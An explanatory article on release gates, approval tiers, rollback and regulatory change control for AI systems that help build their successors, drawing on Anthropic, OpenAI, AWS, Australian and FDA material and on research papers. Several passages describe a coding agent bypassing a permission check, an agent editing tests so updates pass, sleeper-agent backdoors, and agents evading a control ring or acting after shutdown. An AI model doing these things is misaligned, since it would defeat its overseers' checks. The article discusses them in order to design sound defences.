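# Release gates and deployment controls for self-improving AI systems

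## What is a release gate, and why does AI that helps build AI need one?

A release gate is a point in the development of an AI system where a change must stop until it meets stated conditions and an accountable person or body approves it. The change may be a new model or something smaller, such as a new tool or revised instructions. Software companies have used release gates for decades to keep faulty code from reaching customers. AI companies now apply them to systems that write software, run experiments and do a growing share of building their own successors. These systems create problems for release gates that ordinary software does not.

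Suppose a company has finished training a new model and wants to sell it. Its written rules set conditions for release. Testers must have measured how much the model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon, and the result must fall below a set level. The security team must have fixed the vulnerabilities it knows about, and the software that watches for misuse must be running. One named executive reads the results and can approve the release, approve it with limits, or refuse it. The limits might restrict the release to two hundred vetted customers and remove the tool that lets the model run code on its own. If she refuses, the model stays unreleased until someone changes it or brings better evidence.

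A release gate needs conditions written in advance, or an executive can fit the standard to the result. Someone specific must be responsible for the decision, or a model can come into use simply because nobody objected. That person must also be able to refuse, or the gate cannot stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes much the same structure in the safety frameworks that some developers have published. These developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and they connect test results to decisions about development and deployment. The standard example of such a capability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

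Deployment controls are limits on how people may use a model once it has passed the gate: who has access, with what tools, under what monitoring, and how the company can withdraw it. The executive's second answer, approval with limits, means approving the model subject to these controls. She decides once, on the evidence available that day, but the controls stay in place and the company can tighten them when it learns something new. Good monitoring can catch misuse that the tests missed, but the company cannot withdraw a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already on the internet, and some effects persist even after a return to the earlier version.

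### From training run to general release

Work on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) starts long before there is a product to sell. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design improvements, write tests to measure them, build the infrastructure to try them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

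In the first and largest part of a training run, the model learns to predict text. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. Throughout the run, engineers save copies of the model called checkpoints. Testers can examine a checkpoint while training continues, and engineers can go back to one if the run goes wrong. Once a version looks good enough, the company's own staff start to use it (internal deployment). Selected outsiders may get it next (limited access), and finally the public or any paying customer (general release).

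Companies do not always take a model through every step, and may stop at any of them. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal system called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then its top model. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company did not plan to release it. If a company's only gate were at general release, such a model would never have to pass it, even if staff were already using the model to build the next one.

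### Degrees of self-improvement

A self-improving AI system is one that helps produce changes to itself or its successors. That covers a great deal, from an agent that keeps notes on what worked last time, through a model that writes the code for the next training run, to a system that designs its successor unaided. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, separate three dimensions along which such systems vary:

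- Persistence is how long the effects of a change last, from a single session to later versions of the system.
- Mutable scope is what the system can modify. At the low end this means its own outputs and stored notes, and at the high end the model's parameters, the tests that judge it and the procedure that generates new changes.
- Loop closure is how much of the cycle (setting tasks, getting feedback, proposing changes, choosing among them, putting them into effect) the system carries out without outside intervention.

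A system can be far along one of these and hardly started on another, and none of them is a measure of intelligence.

The same paper illustrates why persistence matters with two hypothetical coding agents that start with the same failure, each stumbling on a way around a permission check. One uses the trick and retains nothing, so the fault ends with the session. The other stores it as a reusable skill because its repair worked and earned a high score. The agent then reuses the skill in later jobs, and a model trained on the records of those jobs may inherit the shortcut.

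Gong and colleagues describe a round of improvement as three steps. An updater generates candidate changes from the system's present state S and its recent experience. An evaluator then selects one of them, Δ. The system moves to its next state, S′ = F(S, Δ), where F is whatever puts the change into effect. A release gate belongs between the second and third steps, after a change has been chosen but before it has altered anything. In their terms, recursive development begins when the updater, the evaluator or the rules for admitting changes can themselves change.

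Anthropic has already moved along part of this scale. *When AI builds itself*, an essay that the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published in June 2026, gives a timeline. Staff wrote everything themselves until 2023, then began copying and pasting short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", has no date and refers to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. The company wrote that it was not there yet and that the outcome was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

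### How much of the work AI already does

The most widely quoted figures come from the same essay. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

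Neither number converts easily into speed. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research objected to the first kind of figure because nobody knows how the fraction of code an AI writes relates to how much faster the engineers go. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, tried to work out a conversion for the second. His simplest model multiplies the amount of code by the amount of everything else a researcher does, each raised to the power of the share of time it took before AI. If coding took half the time and AI sped up nothing else, eight times the code would multiply research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

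Different assumptions about how far code can substitute for other work barely change that result, but the gain drops to around two if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. Even a gain of that size would not make the company as a whole advance 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one formula he cites, researchers who do 2.8 times as much work speed up overall progress by about 1.8 times. That is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace, which the company used as a threshold.

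The evidence that AI can do research is more mixed than the evidence that it can code. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up. A group of Claude agents also worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

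Judgement about what to try next still looks like the weak point. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, Mythos Preview proposed the better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The second figure seems more relevant than the first to whether anyone could leave a model to direct research.

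More recent figures show the share rising quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, grades work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

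OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The ratio measures effort, and an agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

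Companies chose to publish all of these figures about themselves. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. An outside check followed in November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the change. METR's researchers used about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Readers cannot fully check their reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that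 METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

### More changes than people can review

Whoever decides at a gate has to understand the change, and people have not become eight times faster at understanding changes. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. It cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes one hour of a ten-hour job and AI cuts the other nine to nothing, the job still takes an hour, all of it review. Anyone in a hurry will then look for ways to shorten review, the only step where the change is checked.

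According to Anthropic figures reported by IT之家, an automatic system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system checks finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These systems control agents at work and are not release gates, but a gate that required human attention for every change would also face more cases than people could review.

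A company in this position can send fewer changes through the gate, slow down, or hand part of the review to AI. Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That improves on what the engineers had managed alone, but most of those bugs would still have got through.

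### When the system supplies the evidence

Using AI to review changes eases the shortage of reviewers, but the system under review may have produced both the change and the case for accepting it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and also checks it. Much of the published evidence on Claude's abilities also relies on Claude's own analysis or grading. Anthropic reported that the success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and a Claude judge decided which sessions counted as successes. For the 26% figure, staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the grades. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to score its agents' success. Even Kwa, who writes from outside the companies, says that Claude checked his mathematics and no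 second human did.

None of this is improper, and it may be the only practical way to get through so much material. It also doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, and Anthropic ran its second set of 127 research moments to check for bias in the judge. But an executive who relies on such numbers at a gate has less independent evidence than they might expect from the number of tests.

Gong and colleagues use a small calculation to show how a faulty evaluator does damage. Suppose one candidate change leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another 30%. Choosing at random would give an average of 20%. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions may choose the second every time, which makes the rate of harmful actions ten percentage points higher than random choice would. If the company then uses the selected outputs to revise the evaluator, the blind spot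 can get worse each round. Gong and colleagues also warn that using a different model as the checker does not ensure independence when the two models share systematic blind spots. Two versions of Claude seem likely to share some, since they come from the same company and probably have much training data in common.

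## Which changes should wait for a human decision?

If people cannot review every change, a company has to choose which ones need human approval. It helps to consider how much the company could undo if a change turned out to be a mistake. The size of a change is a poor guide, because a one-line edit to a permission check can do more harm than a month of new features. A change is irreversible when its important effects remain after the company withdraws it. Few changes are completely irreversible, but a model generally gets harder to take back with each step toward public release.

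### What a company can take back at each step

Starting a large training run uses money and computing time that the company cannot recover, but it is otherwise almost fully reversible. Engineers can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or delete every copy, and there is little else to clean up if the model has touched nothing outside the training system. But someone can steal a useful checkpoint, and the company cannot delete the thief's copy. The model may also have working tools during reinforcement learning, and stopping the run does not undo what it has already done with them to outside systems.

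A company can quickly end an internal deployment by closing every account, and this largely reverses the deployment if the model only answers staff questions. A model that does research leaves much more behind. It may have written code that other code now depends on, run experiments that shaped the next design, and produced text that went into a successor's training data. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, even a month of internal use would leave a great deal in place. These lasting effects are the main argument for a waiting period before internal use.

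With limited outside access, some of the outputs are on other people's computers. The company can still cut off its two hundred vetted customers. It can also warn them about a fault or ask them to delete files, because it knows who they are and can keep logs of what they did. It cannot make them forget what they learned, and it has to trust what they say about whether they trained their own models on the outputs.

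After general release, the company can still switch off a hosted model (one that runs on computers the company controls), but it can no longer trace where the model's outputs went. They end up in software, in other companies' models, and on public web pages that later training runs collect. Switching the model off also becomes more disruptive as businesses build products on it. If a hospital relies on the model, withdrawing it suddenly could do more harm than leaving a known, minor fault in place.

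Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut the model down. It can remove its own download page, but anyone with a copy can keep running, sharing and altering the model without monitoring. A corrected version replaces the faulty one only where a user chooses to install it. The model's safeguards may not last either, since studies that Gong and colleagues review found that further training can weaken earlier safety behaviour, even when the training looks harmless. Publishing the weights has the strongest case for waiting for a human decision because the company can't reverse it.

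### What survives a rollback

A rollback restores the earlier version of whatever changed, but it does not undo all the effects the changed version had while in use. Suppose a company finds a fault in version 7 of its model after six weeks of internal use and goes back to version 6. Version 8, already in training, may have learned from data that version 7 wrote. Staff may be using tools it built, and other agents may have saved its methods as reusable skills.

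Some of this is very hard to spot. In experiments on "subliminal learning", models passed on traits through data they had generated, even though nothing in the visible content expressed the trait, so a person reading the data would have found nothing to remove. In the "sleeper agents" experiments, researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models, and those behaviours could survive later safety training. Such studies show ways risk could carry over, but Gong and colleagues, who cite both, caution that they do not necessarily show it building up over rounds of self-improvement.

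The same paper suggests keeping a record of descent, a graph in which each version, dataset and tool is a point and each line links one of them to something derived from it. When a fault turns up, the company can then count how many descendants it may have reached, how many generations it may have passed through, and how long it went unnoticed. The record should distinguish descendants that passed a test from those that nobody has tested. Even a complete record shows only where a fault may have spread, and two models may share a fault for some other reason, so someone still has to test them.

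Deleting everything that depends on a bad skill may also remove useful abilities, and an effect spread across a model's weights may be impossible to remove cleanly. A company cannot easily reconstruct a record of what each change was built on after an incident, so it makes sense for a gate to require that record before the change goes ahead.

### What waiting costs

In an example with invented numbers, a new model has a 2% chance of a serious hidden fault. Delaying release for four more weeks of testing would find the fault, if it exists, 60% of the time, but would lose 4 units of value. The delay therefore prevents the loss from the fault in 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of cases.

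The hold is worth 4 units only if the fault would cause a loss of more than about 333. It saves 0.6 on average if the loss would be 50, and 60 if the loss would be 5,000. The same fault might cause a loss of 50 in a hosted model that the company can switch off and repair within a day, and 5,000 in published weights that nobody can recall.

The probabilities in such a calculation are guesses, and a company that wants to release will be tempted to guess low. In this example, the guesses would have to be very wrong to change the answer. A hold is justified if the chance of a fault is above about 0.13% when 5,000 is at stake, or above about 13% when 50 is at stake. Cases between these two are harder to decide.

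The company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. If the first hold finds nothing, a fault is less likely, and a second four-week hold would save about 24 units. A third would save about 10 and a fourth just under 4, so the company should release after twelve weeks. This assumes that each round finds 60% of what the last one missed, which is probably too generous, since the remaining faults are likely to be harder to find. It also assumes that people spend the time testing, because waiting alone doesn't make the model safer.

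The 4 units may cover the company's lost sales but not what everyone else loses by waiting. If the model would have helped hospitals or found security flaws before attackers did, the total loss from the delay might be 100, and the hold would not be worthwhile even with 5,000 at stake. The company can also underestimate the loss that the hold is meant to prevent. Most of a 5,000-unit loss may fall on outsiders, and a company that counts only its own share might put the figure at 50.

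Some losses, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, can't sensibly be given a value to weigh against a release's benefits. If the company treats such a loss as infinite, it has to reject every release that carries any chance of it. If it picks a finite number, that choice largely determines whether the release goes ahead. It seems better to set a fixed limit on the probability of such a loss, which no expected benefit can override. Someone still has to judge whether a particular model is under the limit.

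### How ordinary practice sorts changes

Nobody does this calculation for every edit. Software teams sort changes into tiers instead, and Amazon's cloud business recommends a scheme of this kind to customers who run AI agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* has three tiers:

| Risk | Typical changes | Checks before the change goes live |
|---|---|---|
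| Low | Minor wording in the agent's instructions, logging settings | Automatic tests only |
| Medium | New tool connections, restructured instructions, adjusted model settings | Automatic tests and review by a colleague |
| High | More autonomy, new kinds of tool, a different model, altered guardrails | Automatic tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

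The automatic tests always run first, so nobody reviews a change that would fail them. AWS also advises teams to rehearse their rollback procedures every quarter, since otherwise they may discover during an incident that the procedures do not work. When an approver does not respond, a riskier change passes to a backup approver and a low-risk one can go through automatically, though automatic approval only makes sense for changes that never needed a release gate.

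A tiered scheme works only if changes are sorted into the right tiers. AWS reserves the lowest tier for edits that cannot materially alter what the agent does, but with a language model it is hard to be sure of that before testing. AWS also puts altered guardrails in the top tier, however small the edit, which is sensible for a self-improving system. Gong and colleagues explain that an unsafe skill affects the jobs that use it, while a change to the procedure for admitting skills can affect many later skills. A company might let a system tighten its own limits without asking, but a person should approve any other edit to the tests, thresholds or approval rules.

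The Australian government has written similar practices into rules for its own departments. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (version 1, August 2025) lists numbered statements with criteria that departments "must" or "should" meet. Under Statement 35, they must introduce a new system in phases, for example by sending it part of the traffic while the old version handles the rest. They must also run readiness checks and follow a change procedure, which typically includes an impact assessment, approvals and a written reason for the deployment. Departments that use somebody else's model should know whether the supplier can update it automatically and whether they can turn that off, because the system may otherwise change without a decision by anyone in the department.

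Phased rollout catches common faults well. Suppose a system handles a million sessions a day and a new version fails in one of every thousand. Sending it 1% of the traffic produces about ten failures on the first day, enough for someone to notice, compared with a thousand in a full launch. If the fault appears once in a million sessions, the same trial has only about a 1% chance per day of revealing it. Most hidden faults that would justify a long hold are probably of this rarer kind, so a smooth rollout is only weak evidence that they are absent.

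*Statement 36* recommends an automatic return to the last stable version for failures that departments have defined in advance as critical. People analyse any other failure and decide what to do. Automatic rollback makes sense because only the older version has a track record. Yet departments "must" phase their rollouts but only "should" have rollback mechanisms. *Statement 25* comes closer to making rollback an obligation, because it requires departments to keep track of model versions and its explanatory notes include setting up a way to return to earlier models.

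Under the Digital Transformation Agency's (2026) addendum for AI agents, published on 4 June 2026, departments must make a human accountable for what their agents decide. The agency lists human intervention for "irreversible or high-risk actions" among the forms of oversight it expects, and recommends building approvals into an agent's decision logic so that the agent cannot bypass them. These rules are for departments that use AI, and an agent's action is a smaller step than releasing a model. But the addendum treats irreversibility as a reason in its own right to involve a person, which AWS's tiers do not.

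### Approving changes before they exist

American makers of AI medical devices can also get planned changes approved together with the device. Normally a maker must apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves by retraining on new data could therefore need repeated applications. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application.

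The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 version. The first part describes each planned change. For example, the maker of software that examines skin photographs might plan to retrain it on more pictures from the same kinds of patient, or to accept pictures from more camera models. The second part is a protocol that sets how the maker will handle data and retrain, test and release each update, and what results an update must achieve. The third part assesses benefits and risks.

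If the retrained software meets the criteria, the maker documents the change and releases it. If it falls short, or if the maker wants a significant change that is not in the plan, the maker usually has to submit a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same division in the August 2025 version. Although the guidance is not binding, the law behind it is, and the FDA warned in its 2024 text that departing from an approved plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review, so a maker cannot loosen the criteria on its own after a disappointing result.

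The FDA will consider plans in which software implements its own updates, and suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. Other countries may follow the American approach. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting these plans.

A company could use such a plan for routine changes to a frontier model, such as moving it to new chips or retraining a misuse filter on recent examples, but the plan would not work for the next model. The FDA wants a plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test and that keep the device within its intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Developers also train a new frontier model to gain abilities that the last one lacked, and they cannot list all of those abilities in advance or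 set pass marks for the ones they have not predicted.

The two cases also differ in who does the checking. The FDA is independent of the maker, and it recommends test data that is separate from the training data and generally comes from several sites. A skin-photograph program does not write its successor's code or grade its own results, while Claude does a good deal of both. The maker can withdraw a faulty update to the program, though this does not help patients already harmed, and the faulty version does not go on to train others.

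The FDA is unsure how widely the method can apply. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, and may change when an outside company updates the underlying model. The FDA is considering options ranging from a note in the maker's own records to official permission before a change, with change control plans as one possibility.

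*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory consultant's commentary on the paper, raises two difficulties that apply at least as strongly to frontier models. The existing quality rules require new checks after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change to trigger them. Makers also have to derive pass marks from a definition of what the device should do, and the FDA does not discuss how to write that definition for a system whose outputs vary.

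The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade could be reasonable for a hosted model, because the company can act on what monitoring finds. If the weights are published, the company can do little about problems it finds later, so it would give up certainty for very little.

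### Too many gates, or too few

Requiring a person to approve every change works poorly because people who approve things all day stop looking at them. If one change in 500 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.8% of the time, and will look efficient for months. AWS warns that requiring a signature for every change slows work and gives teams a reason to go around the process, and that people tend to skip heavy procedures in emergencies. This is vendor advice, not a study, but it fits the review bottleneck that Anthropic reported. A gate that nobody takes seriously may be worse than none, because everyone downstream assumes that somebody has checked the change.

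The opposite danger is that many small changes add up without a person reviewing any of them. For example, an agent might take a harmful action in 1% of test cases, then receive a hundred updates that each raise the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. In a test of 1,000 cases, the original version would fail about ten times, but it could easily fail seven or thirteen times by chance. One update adds one failure on average, which is too few to distinguish from chance. If each version only has to do about as well as the one before, all hundred updates could pass, and the agent would end up doing harm in 11% of cases.

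If the company tests every version against the last one that a person approved, the drift should become visible at around the tenth update, when failures have roughly doubled. The company can then let small changes through automatically and call in a person once the total change passes a set limit. Adding more gates would not help much, because a person looking at one update would see as little as the automatic test did. Similarly, Gong and colleagues recommend measuring each update with the same evaluator and test conditions, and also tracking the results over the whole sequence of updates.

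An FDA rule similarly prevents companies from changing the baseline for comparison without outside review. Many devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the older one as the FDA originally authorised it, without any changes made under the plan. The altered version can become the new point of comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

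Comparing updates against a fixed baseline still won't reveal changes that the tests don't measure. For example, one update might let an agent read private files and another might let it send email. Each could pass its own tests, but together they would allow the agent to leak the files. Gong and colleagues add that once a system has revised how it generates changes, tests designed for the old method may not cover what the new one produces. A company therefore also needs a full human review at regular intervals, even when no single change has triggered one. The testers should examine the whole system and be free to go beyond the planned tests.

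## How can a gate be kept out of reach of the system it judges?

A release gate is only useful if the system under review cannot change it. In the improvement round that Gong and colleagues describe, the gate comes just before the selected change takes effect, but that change may itself edit the gate. For example, a coding agent might propose a faster way to run the tests, using code that counts a test as passed even if it never finishes. Every later update would then be easier to approve.

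A reviewer who looks at the update as a whole could easily miss such an edit. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that reviewers should instead identify each lasting change an update makes to the system.

Gong and colleagues separate evidence from approval. Testers run a candidate change in an isolated copy of the system, and the results inform a decision. Good results alone do not authorise anyone to put the change into effect or widen the system's permissions. Whoever proposes changes should not also be able to approve them. Changes to the evaluator or the update procedure must be approved by an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.

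A program can decide on routine changes, as long as the system being judged cannot edit that program. Someone must still be able to correct the program, and that should be a person. The separation must exist in the access rights as well as in the written policy. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, which may include code that controls who can change the tests.

Some experimental systems already let an agent rewrite its own harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and code around the model, while keeping other parts out of its reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps every safeguard, including isolated sandboxes and a scan for agents that cheat on the tests, in parts that the agent cannot modify. It also recommends that people review the rewritten code before using it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid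 Certificates*, freezes the model and allows changes only to the harness and a small add-on that steers the model.

If the tests are frozen forever, they may stop matching the real task. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to the system's own evaluator, but only where its results differ from those of a separate real-world evaluator. Other edits can change only the components on a fixed list. These limits can reject useful changes, according to the paper.

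### Soni's release gates, step by step

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) describes a complete set of such gates and builds them into Antahkarana, open software for running AI agents.

Developers write the acceptance tests for a feature before the feature itself. Each test runs automatically and checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, such as "zero injected instructions cause a real action". A new feature must pass its own tests and all the earlier ones. When the system later proposes a change to itself, the change must meet criteria that the system did not choose.

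The software gives an agent only one way to act on the outside world. A risk scorer rates each proposed action, and a separate component called the control ring reads the score and returns a verdict, from "allow" to "hard-block". Only an "allow" verdict produces a token, which works once and only for that action. The components that send messages or change files do nothing without a token.

The system can also propose changes to its own policy. The proposal format has terms for risk thresholds and blocked categories but none for the tests or the verifier, so the system cannot propose changes to them. A fixed pipeline tests each proposal and independently determines whether it tightens or loosens the policy. Changes that tighten the policy can take effect automatically, but a person must approve any that loosen it. In Soni's demonstration, the system responded to some near misses by lowering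 its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, so that it would report more actions. The pipeline also closes any proposal whose measured effect differs from its predicted effect.

Changes to the system's abilities, such as a new strategy for answering questions, must meet five further conditions:

- The change brings a strict, verified gain and has passed an attack by testers. A tie is not enough.
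- The system that proposes the change cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- The software records where each change came from and can reverse it in a single step.
- The acceptance tests include fresh ones, so the system cannot keep fitting itself to old questions.
- The gate measures whether answers are correct by an external standard and ignores how confident the model claims to be.

Soni then tests the checker meant to confirm these rules. A checker with a bug that hides every failure would report no problems, just as a working one would for a sound system. Soni therefore builds deliberately broken versions of the system, each of which permits something forbidden, and the checker must find the fault and return the shortest series of steps that leads to it. It found a four-step series that bypasses the control ring, a five-step one that reuses a token, and an eight-step one in which an agent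 keeps acting after a shutdown. The broken versions stay in the test suite, so the suite fails if someone later disables the checker by accident.

### What Soni's results cover

The checker examined all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the software. It found none in which an agent acted without a token, used a token twice or acted after a shutdown. Soni then followed the software through six more releases, in which the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. The core rules held in every release without changes, and one release added three capabilities without needing a new rule.

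The checker covered all 72 possible inputs to the gate that judges self-improvement and caught all five broken versions. Soni also ran this gate with real models. A small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after the gate accepted a strategy the model had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. The gate accepted no candidates on tasks a model could already do.

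Soni wrote the system, the rules and the tests alone, and describes the results as self-graded. Soni plans to invite outside attacks but reports no results yet. The rise to 70% comes from one run. The results table lists all six core rules under the 291-state check, but the paper describes that check, and the broken versions, for only three of them.

The most serious limit seems to be that the proof does not cover the learned parts of the system. If the risk scorer gives a dangerous action a low score, the control ring issues a valid token and the action goes ahead without breaking any rule. The 72-input check has a similar gap. It shows that the gate decides correctly when it receives correct information about whether a gain is real and whether the attack failed, but it cannot show that this information is correct, and a system that games its tests would make the information false.

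We can also learn little from the two rejected candidates about how often the gate makes mistakes. A gate that misses half of all bad candidates would still catch both of them a quarter of the time. The control ring has a better record. It blocked all 432 attacks in a collection of injected instructions, though other kinds of attack might succeed.

### How small error rates add up

The miss rate matters because a self-improving system goes through its gate many times. Suppose 5% of proposed updates are harmful and the gate misses 10% of those. A harmful update then gets through in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of rounds. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, over 100 rounds and above 99% over 1,000 rounds.

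The gate can miss only about 1% of harmful updates if the chance of one getting through is to stay under 5% over 100 rounds. Testers would have to plant about 300 harmful updates and see the gate catch every one before they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%.

This arithmetic assumes that rounds are independent, but in practice mistakes probably cluster. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the gate has a blind spot for the one kind of harm this system produces, and that otherwise it catches everything. The average is still 0.5% per round, but the chance of at least one harmful update in 100 rounds falls to about 10%. If the blind spot exists, however, about five harmful updates get through, and repeating the same tests will not find them. The chance of at least one harmful update cannot exceed the sum of the chances in each round, here 50%, regardless of how the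 rounds depend on each other.

The miss rate may also rise over time, because an updater that learns from the gate's past decisions gets better at producing changes that pass, including changes whose flaws the gate cannot detect. A model that recognises when it is being tested would raise the miss rate further.

Useless changes can also pass by luck within a single round. If an updater proposes 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This again assumes the results are independent. Candidates tested on the same questions tend to have correlated results, so the true chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

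### Requiring a proof

A gate that never accepted a bad change would avoid this problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a system that changes itself only after a mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that measures success.

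The machine rewrites itself only after proving that doing so now would bring higher utility than leaving its code unchanged. The proof must account for the better rewrite the machine might find if it kept searching, so the machine does not simply adopt the first improvement it finds.

Unlike the designs above, a Gödel machine has no protected gate. It can replace even the program that searches for proofs, as long as the current program first proves that the replacement is worthwhile. Its safety therefore depends on its axioms. The proof shows that a rewrite increases the utility function as written, so if that function omits something people care about, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

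Such a machine must also ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine would also run out of time before finding some proofs that do exist. For today's AI systems, the axioms are the bigger obstacle, because they would have to describe accurately how a language model behaves after retraining and how the world responds to it. Better theorem-proving would not help much without such a formal description.

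Proof can still work for narrower claims. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses it to check small changes to a model's weights. If each unit of change shifts the model's behaviour by at most L, and the behaviour is m away from a safety boundary, then a change smaller than m/L cannot cross the boundary.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The verifier accepted about 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, but this result depended on an estimate of L. With a proved value of L, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 adjustable parameters. The method also needs a mathematical definition of the safety boundary, which is hard to write for a property like honesty.

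### Replacing proof with a budget for errors

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and accept a small, fixed chance of error. They put the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance rule and the error records in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot rewrite. Any change to that layer needs a separate justification. The records need protection because a system that could erase its failed attempts could keep trying until a change passed by chance.

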